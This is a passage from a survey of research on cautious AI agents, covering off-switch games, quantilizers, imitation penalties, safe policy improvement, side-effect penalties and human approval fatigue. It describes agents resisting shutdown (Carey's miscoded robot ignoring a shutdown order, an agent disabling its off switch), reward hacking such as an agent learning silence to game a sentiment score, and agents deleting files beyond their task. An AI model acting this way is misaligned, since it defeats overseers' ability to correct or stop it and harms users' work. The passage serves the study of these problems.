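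Inside the boundary, the agent acts until evidence shows that acting is harmful, which is the opposite of a conservative default. This is acceptable only because the assumption about distance limits the damage. With L = 1, the loss from a single mistake inside the boundary is roughly 14 times the largest possible gain from one action, which is small over a million rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any single mistake in their model stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough. The model therefore doesn't cover harm that no amount of later success could make up for. Liaw and Plaut also assume that abstaining is always safe, which is false for a car on a motorway.

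### The off-switch game

An agent that can ask for help may still have a reason not to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot benefits from letting a human overrule it. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

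Suppose the clean-up agent thinks there is a 60% chance that deleting a folder would be worth 10 points to the developer, and a 40% chance that it would cost 5:

| | Deletion helps (60%) | Deletion harms (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete immediately | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 2 points more than deleting immediately, because the developer prevents the harmful deletion and allows the helpful one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always makes the right choice, a robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot doesn't need to be built to obey, because the human's decision gives it information about its own goal.

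The same paper shows how this incentive can disappear. Suppose the developer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. Waiting is then worth 6 − 8e, so the agent should wait only if e is below 25%. If the agent is 99% sure that deletion would help, it should wait only if e is below about 0.5%. If it is certain, any chance of a mistake is a reason to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

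Making the robot less certain is not enough to solve this, because a robot that underestimates what it knows asks about things it could have done well alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot's uncertainty protects people only if its designers have described the possible goals correctly, and that an off switch is most needed when they haven't. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In one of Carey's examples, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be. In half of those cases, the robot takes an action that loses the human 50 points, believing that it gains 54. It ignores an order to shut down because shutting down isn't the better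 choice under any goal it considers possible. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2 points, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

If a separate piece of code forces the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify even if the rest of the system is faulty, much like the simple controller in a Simplex design. But a faulty robot may still avoid the situations in which the module works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can also backfire, because a robot with the correct goal might then shut down for the reward and do nothing useful.

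### When the human knows less than the agent

The off-switch game assumes that the human can judge the proposal. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and give an example about deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

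| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, without revealing which code it has, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The agent should therefore sometimes act without asking the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and they both have the same goal.

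The problem disappears if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed. The human would then approve only compatible code, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, can sometimes make the agent defer less often. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which agents of this type shut down when they should. Two of them are that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

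### Why a reliable system must be able to give up

All these agents depend on an estimate of their own uncertainty. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove that a system that is never wrong must sometimes answer "I don't know", even about basic arithmetic.

They use *consistent reasoning* to mean giving correct answers to different wordings of the same problem. In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in as little time as possible. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the answer is to use only the faster one, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the time is equally good. A question can give a rate as a fraction or as a computer program that calculates it to any desired accuracy.

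The paradox is that some AI can answer every problem correctly if each has only one permitted wording, but any AI that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. The questions it gets wrong contain its own code. In outline, a program calculates two rates that look equal for as long as a copy of the AI is working on the question. Once the copy has chosen a treatment, the program makes the other treatment very slightly faster in the later decimal places, so the AI's answer is wrong.

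Bastounis and colleagues prove that no separate checker can detect such errors on every input. They also prove that choosing at random doesn't help, because no randomised checker can guarantee better than a 50% chance of being right on every input. They conclude that an AI with general human-like intelligence cannot be "almost sure". That holds only for guarantees that cover every possible question, so an AI can still correctly answer 95% of the questions people actually ask.

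A system can avoid all errors if it is allowed to give up. Bastounis and colleagues describe one that takes a question and a time limit, and within that time returns either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". To compare rates of 0.5 and 0.5001, it could calculate both to five decimal places, see that they differ and answer. If the rates are equal, it never finds a difference, however many decimal places it calculates, so it always gives up. The time limit is necessary because no program can work out in advance, for every question, whether more time would produce an answer.

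Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, warns against applying the theorem directly to language models, because they don't reason consistently enough to meet its assumptions. A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low also doesn't compute the function that the theorem requires. The questions that an AI is guaranteed to fail are unlikely to come up by accident, because each includes the code that the AI uses for arithmetic.

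Ravikumar still thinks that the practical version of the ability is important and that common tests discourage it. On MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and declining to answer earns nothing. He proposes recording abstentions separately from wrong answers. He also separates abstaining for lack of knowledge from refusing because a policy forbids the answer, since a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

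### What human supervisors miss

Recognising uncertainty helps an agent only if the person it asks can resolve it. The guarantees from Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor learns to be almost as careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in an application where no mentor is almost always safe. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a mentor when acting alone looks risky. Its guarantee is much like Cohen and Hutter's, and it stops applying to any kind of event once a mentor has caused one.

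People often miss danger in work that looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent on programming tasks. The agent sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

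A good answer can also come too late. In Plaut and colleagues' models, the mentor answers before the agent has to act, and the off-switch game has no penalty for asking. In the folder example, waiting gains 2 points, so deleting immediately is better if the delay loses more than 2. Delays can also grow quickly when many machines ask at once, as happened when Waymo's confirmation requests backed up.

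Supervisors may also approve requests without examining them, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from a comparison described by Hyrax, in which testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was explaining why it had made automatic checks the default.

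Suppose one command in 10,000 would cause a disaster. Over 10,000 commands, an unsupervised agent has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. If it asks about every command and the supervisor blocks 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the chance is still 58%. The theoretical models leave out part of this problem because they assume that a mentor's answers stay equally good however many questions the agent asks. If the supervisor's attention declines as it did in this test, extra questions about harmless commands make the answers about dangerous ones worse.

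The wording of requests matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to decide sensibly. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. The human in Garber and colleagues' example faces the same difficulty, having to approve code without knowing which version it is for.

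People seem to pay more attention when they review larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. The gap may partly reflect taste, since a user can reject a plan that is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising differently rather than less, although interrupting prevents harm only if the harm unfolds slowly enough for someone to notice.

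Letting users write rules in advance would reduce the number of requests, but the rules can be too permissive. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares this approach with asking users about each action as it arises. Participants who were asked each time approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. In the first group of 94 participants, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points fewer of these actions than those who were asked each time.

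## Staying close to familiar behaviour

Supervisors who review an agent's actions one at a time often miss the dangerous ones, and the checkers and guardrails described earlier also have to judge each action. Other methods avoid these judgments by limiting how far an agent can depart from something people already have reason to trust, such as a policy that has worked before or the present state of the world.

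### Choosing at random from the better actions

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free disk space and scores each response by how many gigabytes it frees. An agent that maximises this score will delete the home directory. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a less extreme agent called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal.

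A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source, such as experienced developers. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top-ranked actions whose base probabilities add up to q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities. With q = 0.01, it draws from the top 1% of what developers would do, and with q = 1 it imitates them.

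Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, and h(a) the expected harm, which is never negative. The limit on harm then follows in three steps:

1. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each by q, and it gives every other action a probability of zero. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts.)
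2. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a)h(a) over all actions, which is therefore at most the sum of D(a)h(a)/q.
3. That is 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

If developers delete the home directory by mistake once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 deletes it at most once in 1,000. In this example, deleting the home directory has the highest score, so the quantilizer reaches that limit exactly and the maximising agent would delete it every time.

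Nobody has to identify the harmful action for this to work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Among agents that keep expected harm within this limit whichever actions turn out to be harmful, none has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Such an agent can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, and a quantilizer already raises the highest-scoring actions to that maximum.

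### Where the limit stops helping

A risk of one in 1,000 is still 100 times the developers' own. That may be tolerable if the harm is a lost afternoon's work, but not if a single rare action can cause a catastrophe. Making the agent more useful also raises the limit on the probability of harm. To reliably find a solution that developers reach only once in 100,000 attempts, the agent needs q = 0.00001, which raises the limit to 100%.

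Repeated choices weaken the limit further, because small risks add up. Over 1,000 decisions, this quantilizer would probably cause at least one disaster, while the developers' own chance would be only about 1%. The limit is weaker still when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires an agent to turn off backups, widen its own permissions and then delete a directory, and developers take each step once in 100 opportunities, independently. They would cause the disaster once in a million times. If each step is in the top 1% when its turn comes, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is certain to take all three.

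An agent can avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans, which keeps the factor at 1/q for the whole run. But it gets only one selection from the top 1% of plans, however long the task. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a partial solution for sequences of choices. It provides an efficient algorithm, assuming that the unknown harm takes the form of a penalty term in the reward.

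The proof also assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee disappears if the score can also leave out unlimited benefits. For example, careful developers make backups before they delete anything. Backups take up space, so a score based on free space ranks responses that include them low, and the quantilizer stops making backups.

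Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. One task scored a hopping robot on how far it leaned forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling over. Agents that maximised the faulty score did badly at the real aim in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than plain imitation at hopping but somewhat worse at the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

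### Recent tests of the same idea

Best-of-n sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers, limits the risk of harm in a similar way. The model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The system can return a harmful answer only if the model has written one, so the probability of harm is at most n times that of a single answer. With n = 100, this is the same factor as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

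*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treated one reward model as the truth and used it to train smaller, imperfect ones, which then chose among answers to 1,000 prompts. The true reward of the chosen answers eventually fell as n increased. A less greedy selection rule avoided the fall. Even when the imperfect models disagreed with the true one only about the top 5% of answers, this rule achieved a true reward 10% higher than best-of-n from about n = 50. This supports Taylor's premise that an imperfect score is most misleading at the top of the ranking.

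A quantilizer's designer has to choose q without knowing which actions are harmful. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data to set a similar limit. The method starts with a safe policy and an untested one, and caps how many times more likely the untested policy can make any action than it was under the safe policy. Records of the safe policy's actions show which ones broke a constraint. The method gives more weight to records of actions the new policy favours, and so estimates the new policy's risk before anyone uses it. It then raises the cap from its safest setting for as long as the estimate, plus a margin, stays within the user's tolerance.

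If most recorded harm comes from actions the new policy avoids, the method allows a much higher cap than the worst-case calculation would. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, moderate limits also improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. But the method needs enough data to measure the risk in question. A thousand records have only a 1% chance of containing an example of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 times, so they can't support a tolerance that strict. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same.

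Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues that agents that optimise less strongly would plan and act less well at everything, and that the safety benefit would probably not be worth the loss. This objection does not refute the mathematical limit.

### When the familiar behaviour is an imitation

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. For language models, the usual source is imitation. Developers train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward while penalising departures from the base model. The standard measure of departure is the *KL divergence*. If π is the new policy and β the base policy, it is

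KL(π‖β) = the sum over all actions a of π(a) × log(π(a)/β(a)).

The KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each action than the base policy does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the base policy takes an action with a probability of one in 1,000 and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

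*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty. This policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(reward/b), where b is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With b = 0.1, one extra point of reward raises a response's probability relative to the others by a factor of about 22,000. However, a response with a base probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

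If the base policy were a trusted person, that last property would exclude everything the person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why an imitator is not an adequate substitute. Training teaches the imitator to give a reasonable probability to what people do, but no finite set of examples can teach it to give zero probability to everything they would refuse to do. Suppose the developers would never delete a home directory, but in an unfamiliar situation the imitator gives this a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that always deletes the directory in that situation diverges from the imitator by only 6.9 nats, although its divergence from the developers is infinite.

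Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of human behaviour and gives simpler models more weight. The proof resembles Cohen and Hutter's argument about unprecedented events, except that here the construction works against safety:

1. Take any model of how the humans behave. A second model makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and then predicts that they will do whatever earns close to the maximum reward.
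2. If the second model takes k extra bits to describe, it starts with at least 1/2ᵏ of the first model's weight and, as in the earlier proof, keeps that share until the event occurs.
3. After the event, the imitator therefore still gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least 1/2ᵏ of its probability. The agent can switch to that behaviour at a total cost of about k bits, however long it continues.

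If k is 20, the total penalty is about 14 nats for the rest of the agent's existence. When the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, maximising it may be very harmful. More training data barely helps, because the theorem holds for any amount of data. As more events become familiar, the remaining new ones take longer to describe, but the description length of the simplest new event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

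To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, and could depart from the base policy by a total of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the agent's allowance. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost nothing to the total.

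An allowance of 10 nats is enough for behaviour that has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model, used as a judge, rated the base model's conversations above the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, even though they left less divergence per word, so a small average divergence per word can be misleading.

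The experiment supports only part of the theory. It used seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent had learned too little. The behaviour was rude rather than dangerous. Silence was a simple strategy for reasons other than maximising reward, so the experiment didn't test the proof's link between simplicity and high reward. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build.

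Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator's average prediction with a pessimistic one. For each action, it uses the lowest probability given by any plausible model of the humans:

| | Move files | Leave files | Delete files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 38% | 2% | 100% |
| Model B | 70% | 29.5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Model C | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

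The missing 20% is the probability of asking for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the humans would. An agent that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the humans, and no finite allowance permits the deletion. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a language model. A group of separately trained models might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where catastrophe is possible.

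*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to the reward instead. In best-of-n sampling, its method lowers an answer's score if the answer is unlike the base model's typical ones, on the grounds that the reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar answers. This method doesn't need a pessimistic imitator, but it works only if the measure of unfamiliarity identifies the answers that exploit the reward model.

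### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

Sometimes the trusted policy is itself a program, such as the controller a company already uses, so no imitator is needed. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes how to improve such a policy from its past records without trying anything new in the real world. The method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions looks best.

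Suppose in one situation the old policy compresses files 60% of the time, moves them 30% and deletes them 10%. Out of 100 records, 60 show compressing, 30 moving and 10 deleting, and the threshold is 20 records. If moving looks better than compressing, the new policy moves files 90% of the time. It still deletes them 10% of the time, even if all ten recorded deletions went extremely well.

Laroche and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the new policy can be than the old one, with high probability, but the limit is small only when the threshold is very large. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, an earlier theorem they build on would require about 8 million records of each move from each square to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a result within 0.1 of the old policy's. Their experiments used thresholds such as 10 or 20, at which their formula allows a loss larger than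 the total reward available, so the evidence for using SPIBB at such thresholds is experimental.

That evidence is fairly strong. "Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" repeated the procedure on the 25-square grid 100,000 times with different records. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average but often produced terrible policies, because it treated one or two lucky records of a rare move as reliable. A variant of SPIBB that can lower but never raise the probability of a poorly recorded action outperformed the old policy even in its worst 1% of runs. This variant has no safety proof, but it was usually safer than the version that has one. When the old policy was poor, both versions were too cautious with small amounts of data, and ordinary learning did better.

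"Safe" here means only "not much worse than before". In the example, if one deletion in ten destroys someone's work, SPIBB keeps that behaviour until it has enough records to change it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this by adding a shield. Designers specify which states are unsafe and which changes of state are possible. The method uses the records to estimate a range for the probability of each change, and blocks any action whose worst-case risk of leading to an unsafe state is too high. It also removes these actions from the old policy before copying it.

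In a Pac-Man-like maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every amount of data tested. The advantage generally shrank as the data grew. In another task, crossing a frozen lake, the shielded agent avoided the holes but never reached the goal when data was scarce.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends safe policy improvement to neural networks that learn while they act, and matches or exceeds strong standard methods on 57 Atari games. Its guarantee relies on keeping each update close to the current policy. Many small updates can still take an agent far from the policy people originally trusted, so the method is better at protecting performance than at keeping behaviour familiar.

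### Preserving what the agent could still do

When there is no trusted policy to copy, an agent can try to leave its surroundings much as they are. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalises changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. Penalising every physical change instead would be impractical, since useful work changes things.

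The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s).

R is the reward for the main task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale is usually the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅). Here is an example with three auxiliary goals and λ = 1:

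| | Build the project | Restore an old version | Install new software | Penalty/Scale | Task reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move files | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Delete files | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 |

The penalty makes the agent move the files instead of deleting them. It counts gains as well as losses, so the extra room for new software also counts against both actions. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because they want to discourage the agent from avoiding being switched off, which would increase its ability to pursue its goals.

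The auxiliary goals need not include anything people care about. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent a side effect. They argue that this works because irreversible changes, such as pushing a crate into a corner, affect an agent's ability to achieve many different goals. The strength of the penalty, λ, matters more than the choice of goals. In most of these tasks, reaching the goal ended the run and so removed all ability to pursue other goals. Success was therefore worth 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

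The choice of what to compare an action with turned out to be critical:

| Comparison | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The starting state | Blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person, because its arrival would change the world |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, then put it back to be destroyed |
| The state if the agent does nothing from now on | Behaved well in all five tests |

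The third comparison worked in every test only when the agent looked several steps ahead. In one test, the agent would be switched off unless it disabled the switch within two steps. An agent that compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step found little difference, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it was therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would have given 250.

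Comparing actions with inaction also assumes that inaction is acceptable. If a car is heading towards an obstacle, braking preserves many abilities that doing nothing would destroy, so AUP would penalise braking heavily.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later tested AUP in SafeLife, a collection of larger puzzles that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), they report that a single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks while avoiding many side effects.

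Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents, for which nobody can calculate the Qᵢ exactly. They replace these values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and compare each proposed action with a designated cautious one, such as deferring to a person. After each action, λ automatically changes by η × (loss − α), where the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

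With α = 0.05 and η = 0.5, a harmful action raises λ by 0.475 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.025. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel a harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below one in 20. This limit holds whatever situations arise, as long as a high enough λ makes the agent fall back on the cautious action and that action is safe enough. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the rates of harm closely matched the chosen targets.

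The method learns from harm after it happens, so someone has to notice each case. It also becomes less cautious during a long run of safe actions. That is reasonable for faulty code that a developer can repair, but a target of one in 20 does not protect against a harm that must never happen.

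## How much caution is worth its cost

Overman and Bayati's method lets the user choose a tolerable rate of harm. Someone also has to choose the quantilizer's q and the β of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which are similar settings. If the probability of harm is known, a short calculation shows when an agent should act. The choice is harder when the probability is unknown, and lawyers and philosophers have long argued about similar choices in debating the precautionary principle.

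### The threshold for acting

The threshold from the comparison of checkers also applies to an agent's own choices. Here B is the benefit of an action if it is safe, H is the harm if it isn't, and the fallback is worth zero. With a probability of harm p, the agent should act only if (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which means that

p < B/(B + H).

If deleting a folder harmlessly gains 1 point and destroying the developer's work loses 10,000, the agent should delete the folder only if the probability of harm is below 1 in 10,001. An agent that is 99.9% sure the deletion is harmless should not delete it, because the risk is still about ten times too high.

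If the fallback causes a loss C, the threshold rises to (B + C)/(B + H). Suppose a full disk will make tonight's backup fail, a loss of 99 points. The agent should then delete if the probability of harm is below 100/10,001, or about 1%. If C is at least as large as H, the fallback is never the better choice.

Paying to ask first makes a bigger difference. Suppose a question costs 0.1 points, the fallback is again worth zero, and the supervisor always approves safe actions. If the supervisor also blocks every dangerous action, asking is the best choice across almost the whole range of probabilities. But the testers in the comparison described earlier blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and with a supervisor like that, asking is almost never best:

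| Supervisor | Act if p is | Ask if p is | Use the fallback if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks every dangerous action | below 1 in 100,000 | in between | above 90% |
| Blocks 13.6% of them | below 1 in 13,600 | in between | above 1 in 9,600 |

### Chow's reject rule

Engineers use the same formula for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as scanned letters into categories. When a classifier is unsure of an input, it can reject it and leave the decision to a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when to reject. In its usual form, the rule assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer and c to a rejection. The classifier should reject an input when the chance that its answer would be wrong is at least c.

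The agent's choice takes this form if we measure how far each result falls short of the best one, B. The shortfall is 0 for a safe action, B for the fallback and B + H for a harmful action. Dividing all three by B + H gives 0, B/(B + H) and 1, so c = B/(B + H), the threshold derived above. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary from one input to the next, and an agent might likewise need a lower threshold for a database than for a log file.

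A classifier doesn't need exact probabilities to follow the rule. With two categories and c = 0.2, it answers if one category has a probability above 80%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it doesn't matter whether that probability is 88% or 96%. An agent likewise only needs to know whether the risk of harm is above or below the threshold, but even that is difficult when the threshold is 1 in 10,001. Its developers would need to see about 30,000 comparable actions without a harmful one to be 95% confident that the risk was low enough.

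### Why most rejected actions are safe

Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A checker catches all 10 but also rejects 5% of the safe actions, or about 5,000. A developer who sees about 500 false alarms for every correct rejection might conclude that the checker is far too strict.

With a benefit of 1 for each safe action, a harm of 10,000 for each dangerous one and a cost of 0.1 for each question, the checker is still well worth having:

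| Rule | Total value |
|---|---|
| Run every action | −10 |
| Block every action | 0 |
| Block what the checker rejects | 94,990 |
| Ask a perfect supervisor about each rejection | 99,489 |
| Ask a supervisor who blocks 13.6% of dangerous actions | 13,089 |

If each harmful action did only 100 points of harm, the checker would prevent 1,000 points of harm but lose 5,000 points of benefit, so the developer would be better off without it. To judge whether the checker is worth using, the developer therefore has to compare the number of false alarms per real alarm with the ratio of H to B.

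Asking a perfect supervisor recovers nearly everything the checker loses. But answering 5,010 questions at 30 seconds each would take about 42 hours, long enough for approval fatigue to set in.

### The argument for holding back

Unlike the formula, a conservative default doesn't need a probability of harm. Its supporters can argue that harm may be irreversible, that a delay usually isn't, and that estimates of risk are least reliable where nobody has a proof of safety. If all of this is true, an agent should hold back whenever nobody has shown an action to be safe.

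The precautionary principle in environmental law rests on similar reasoning. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. A conservative default puts the same burden on an agent's proposed action.

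### Inaction can also do harm

Irreversible harm deserves special weight because the agent can't correct it later. An agent that keeps an unneeded folder today can delete it tomorrow, but it can't restore a deleted file that has no backup.

The strongest objection to caution is that holding back can also do irreversible harm. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps useful ones from people who need them. Banning nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

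One of Sunstein's examples is a proposal to lower the US limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. It would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. Some researchers think that spending on this scale causes deaths by making people poorer, and by one estimate $200 million would cause nearly 30. Sunstein doesn't endorse that figure, but if it is even plausible, a rule against all plausible risks to life forbids both the old limit and the new one.

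The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the objection that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that few people hold. Most versions apply only to serious harm, and the risks of acting and not acting often differ greatly. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends putting the burden of proof on companies because it makes them investigate the risks of their own products. Proof-carrying code gives programmers a similar incentive.

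A conservative default avoids paralysis by allowing the fallback without a proof that it is safe. The clean-up agent, for example, can always leave the folder alone. This exemption is reasonable only if designers have examined the fallback separately. For a car in fast traffic, it may be impossible to prove that either continuing or stopping is safe. If both need a proof, Sunstein's objection applies in full, and the car has to compare the risks.

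### Delay can be irreversible

Waiting often helps because information arrives in the meantime. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts this as a reason for delay but adds that delay can also cause many deaths, as in a pandemic. An agency may be unable to calculate how many deaths a delay would cause because it lacks the information it is waiting for.

Delay is not always safe, because harm may already be under way. Suppose a security agent sees what may be an intruder copying customer records. It can't prove that disconnecting the server is safe, because a hospital might be using it. Under a conservative default, the agent leaves the server connected, and by morning an intruder may have stolen the records, which can't be undone. The Rio Declaration, by contrast, warns against using uncertainty as a reason to let a threat continue.

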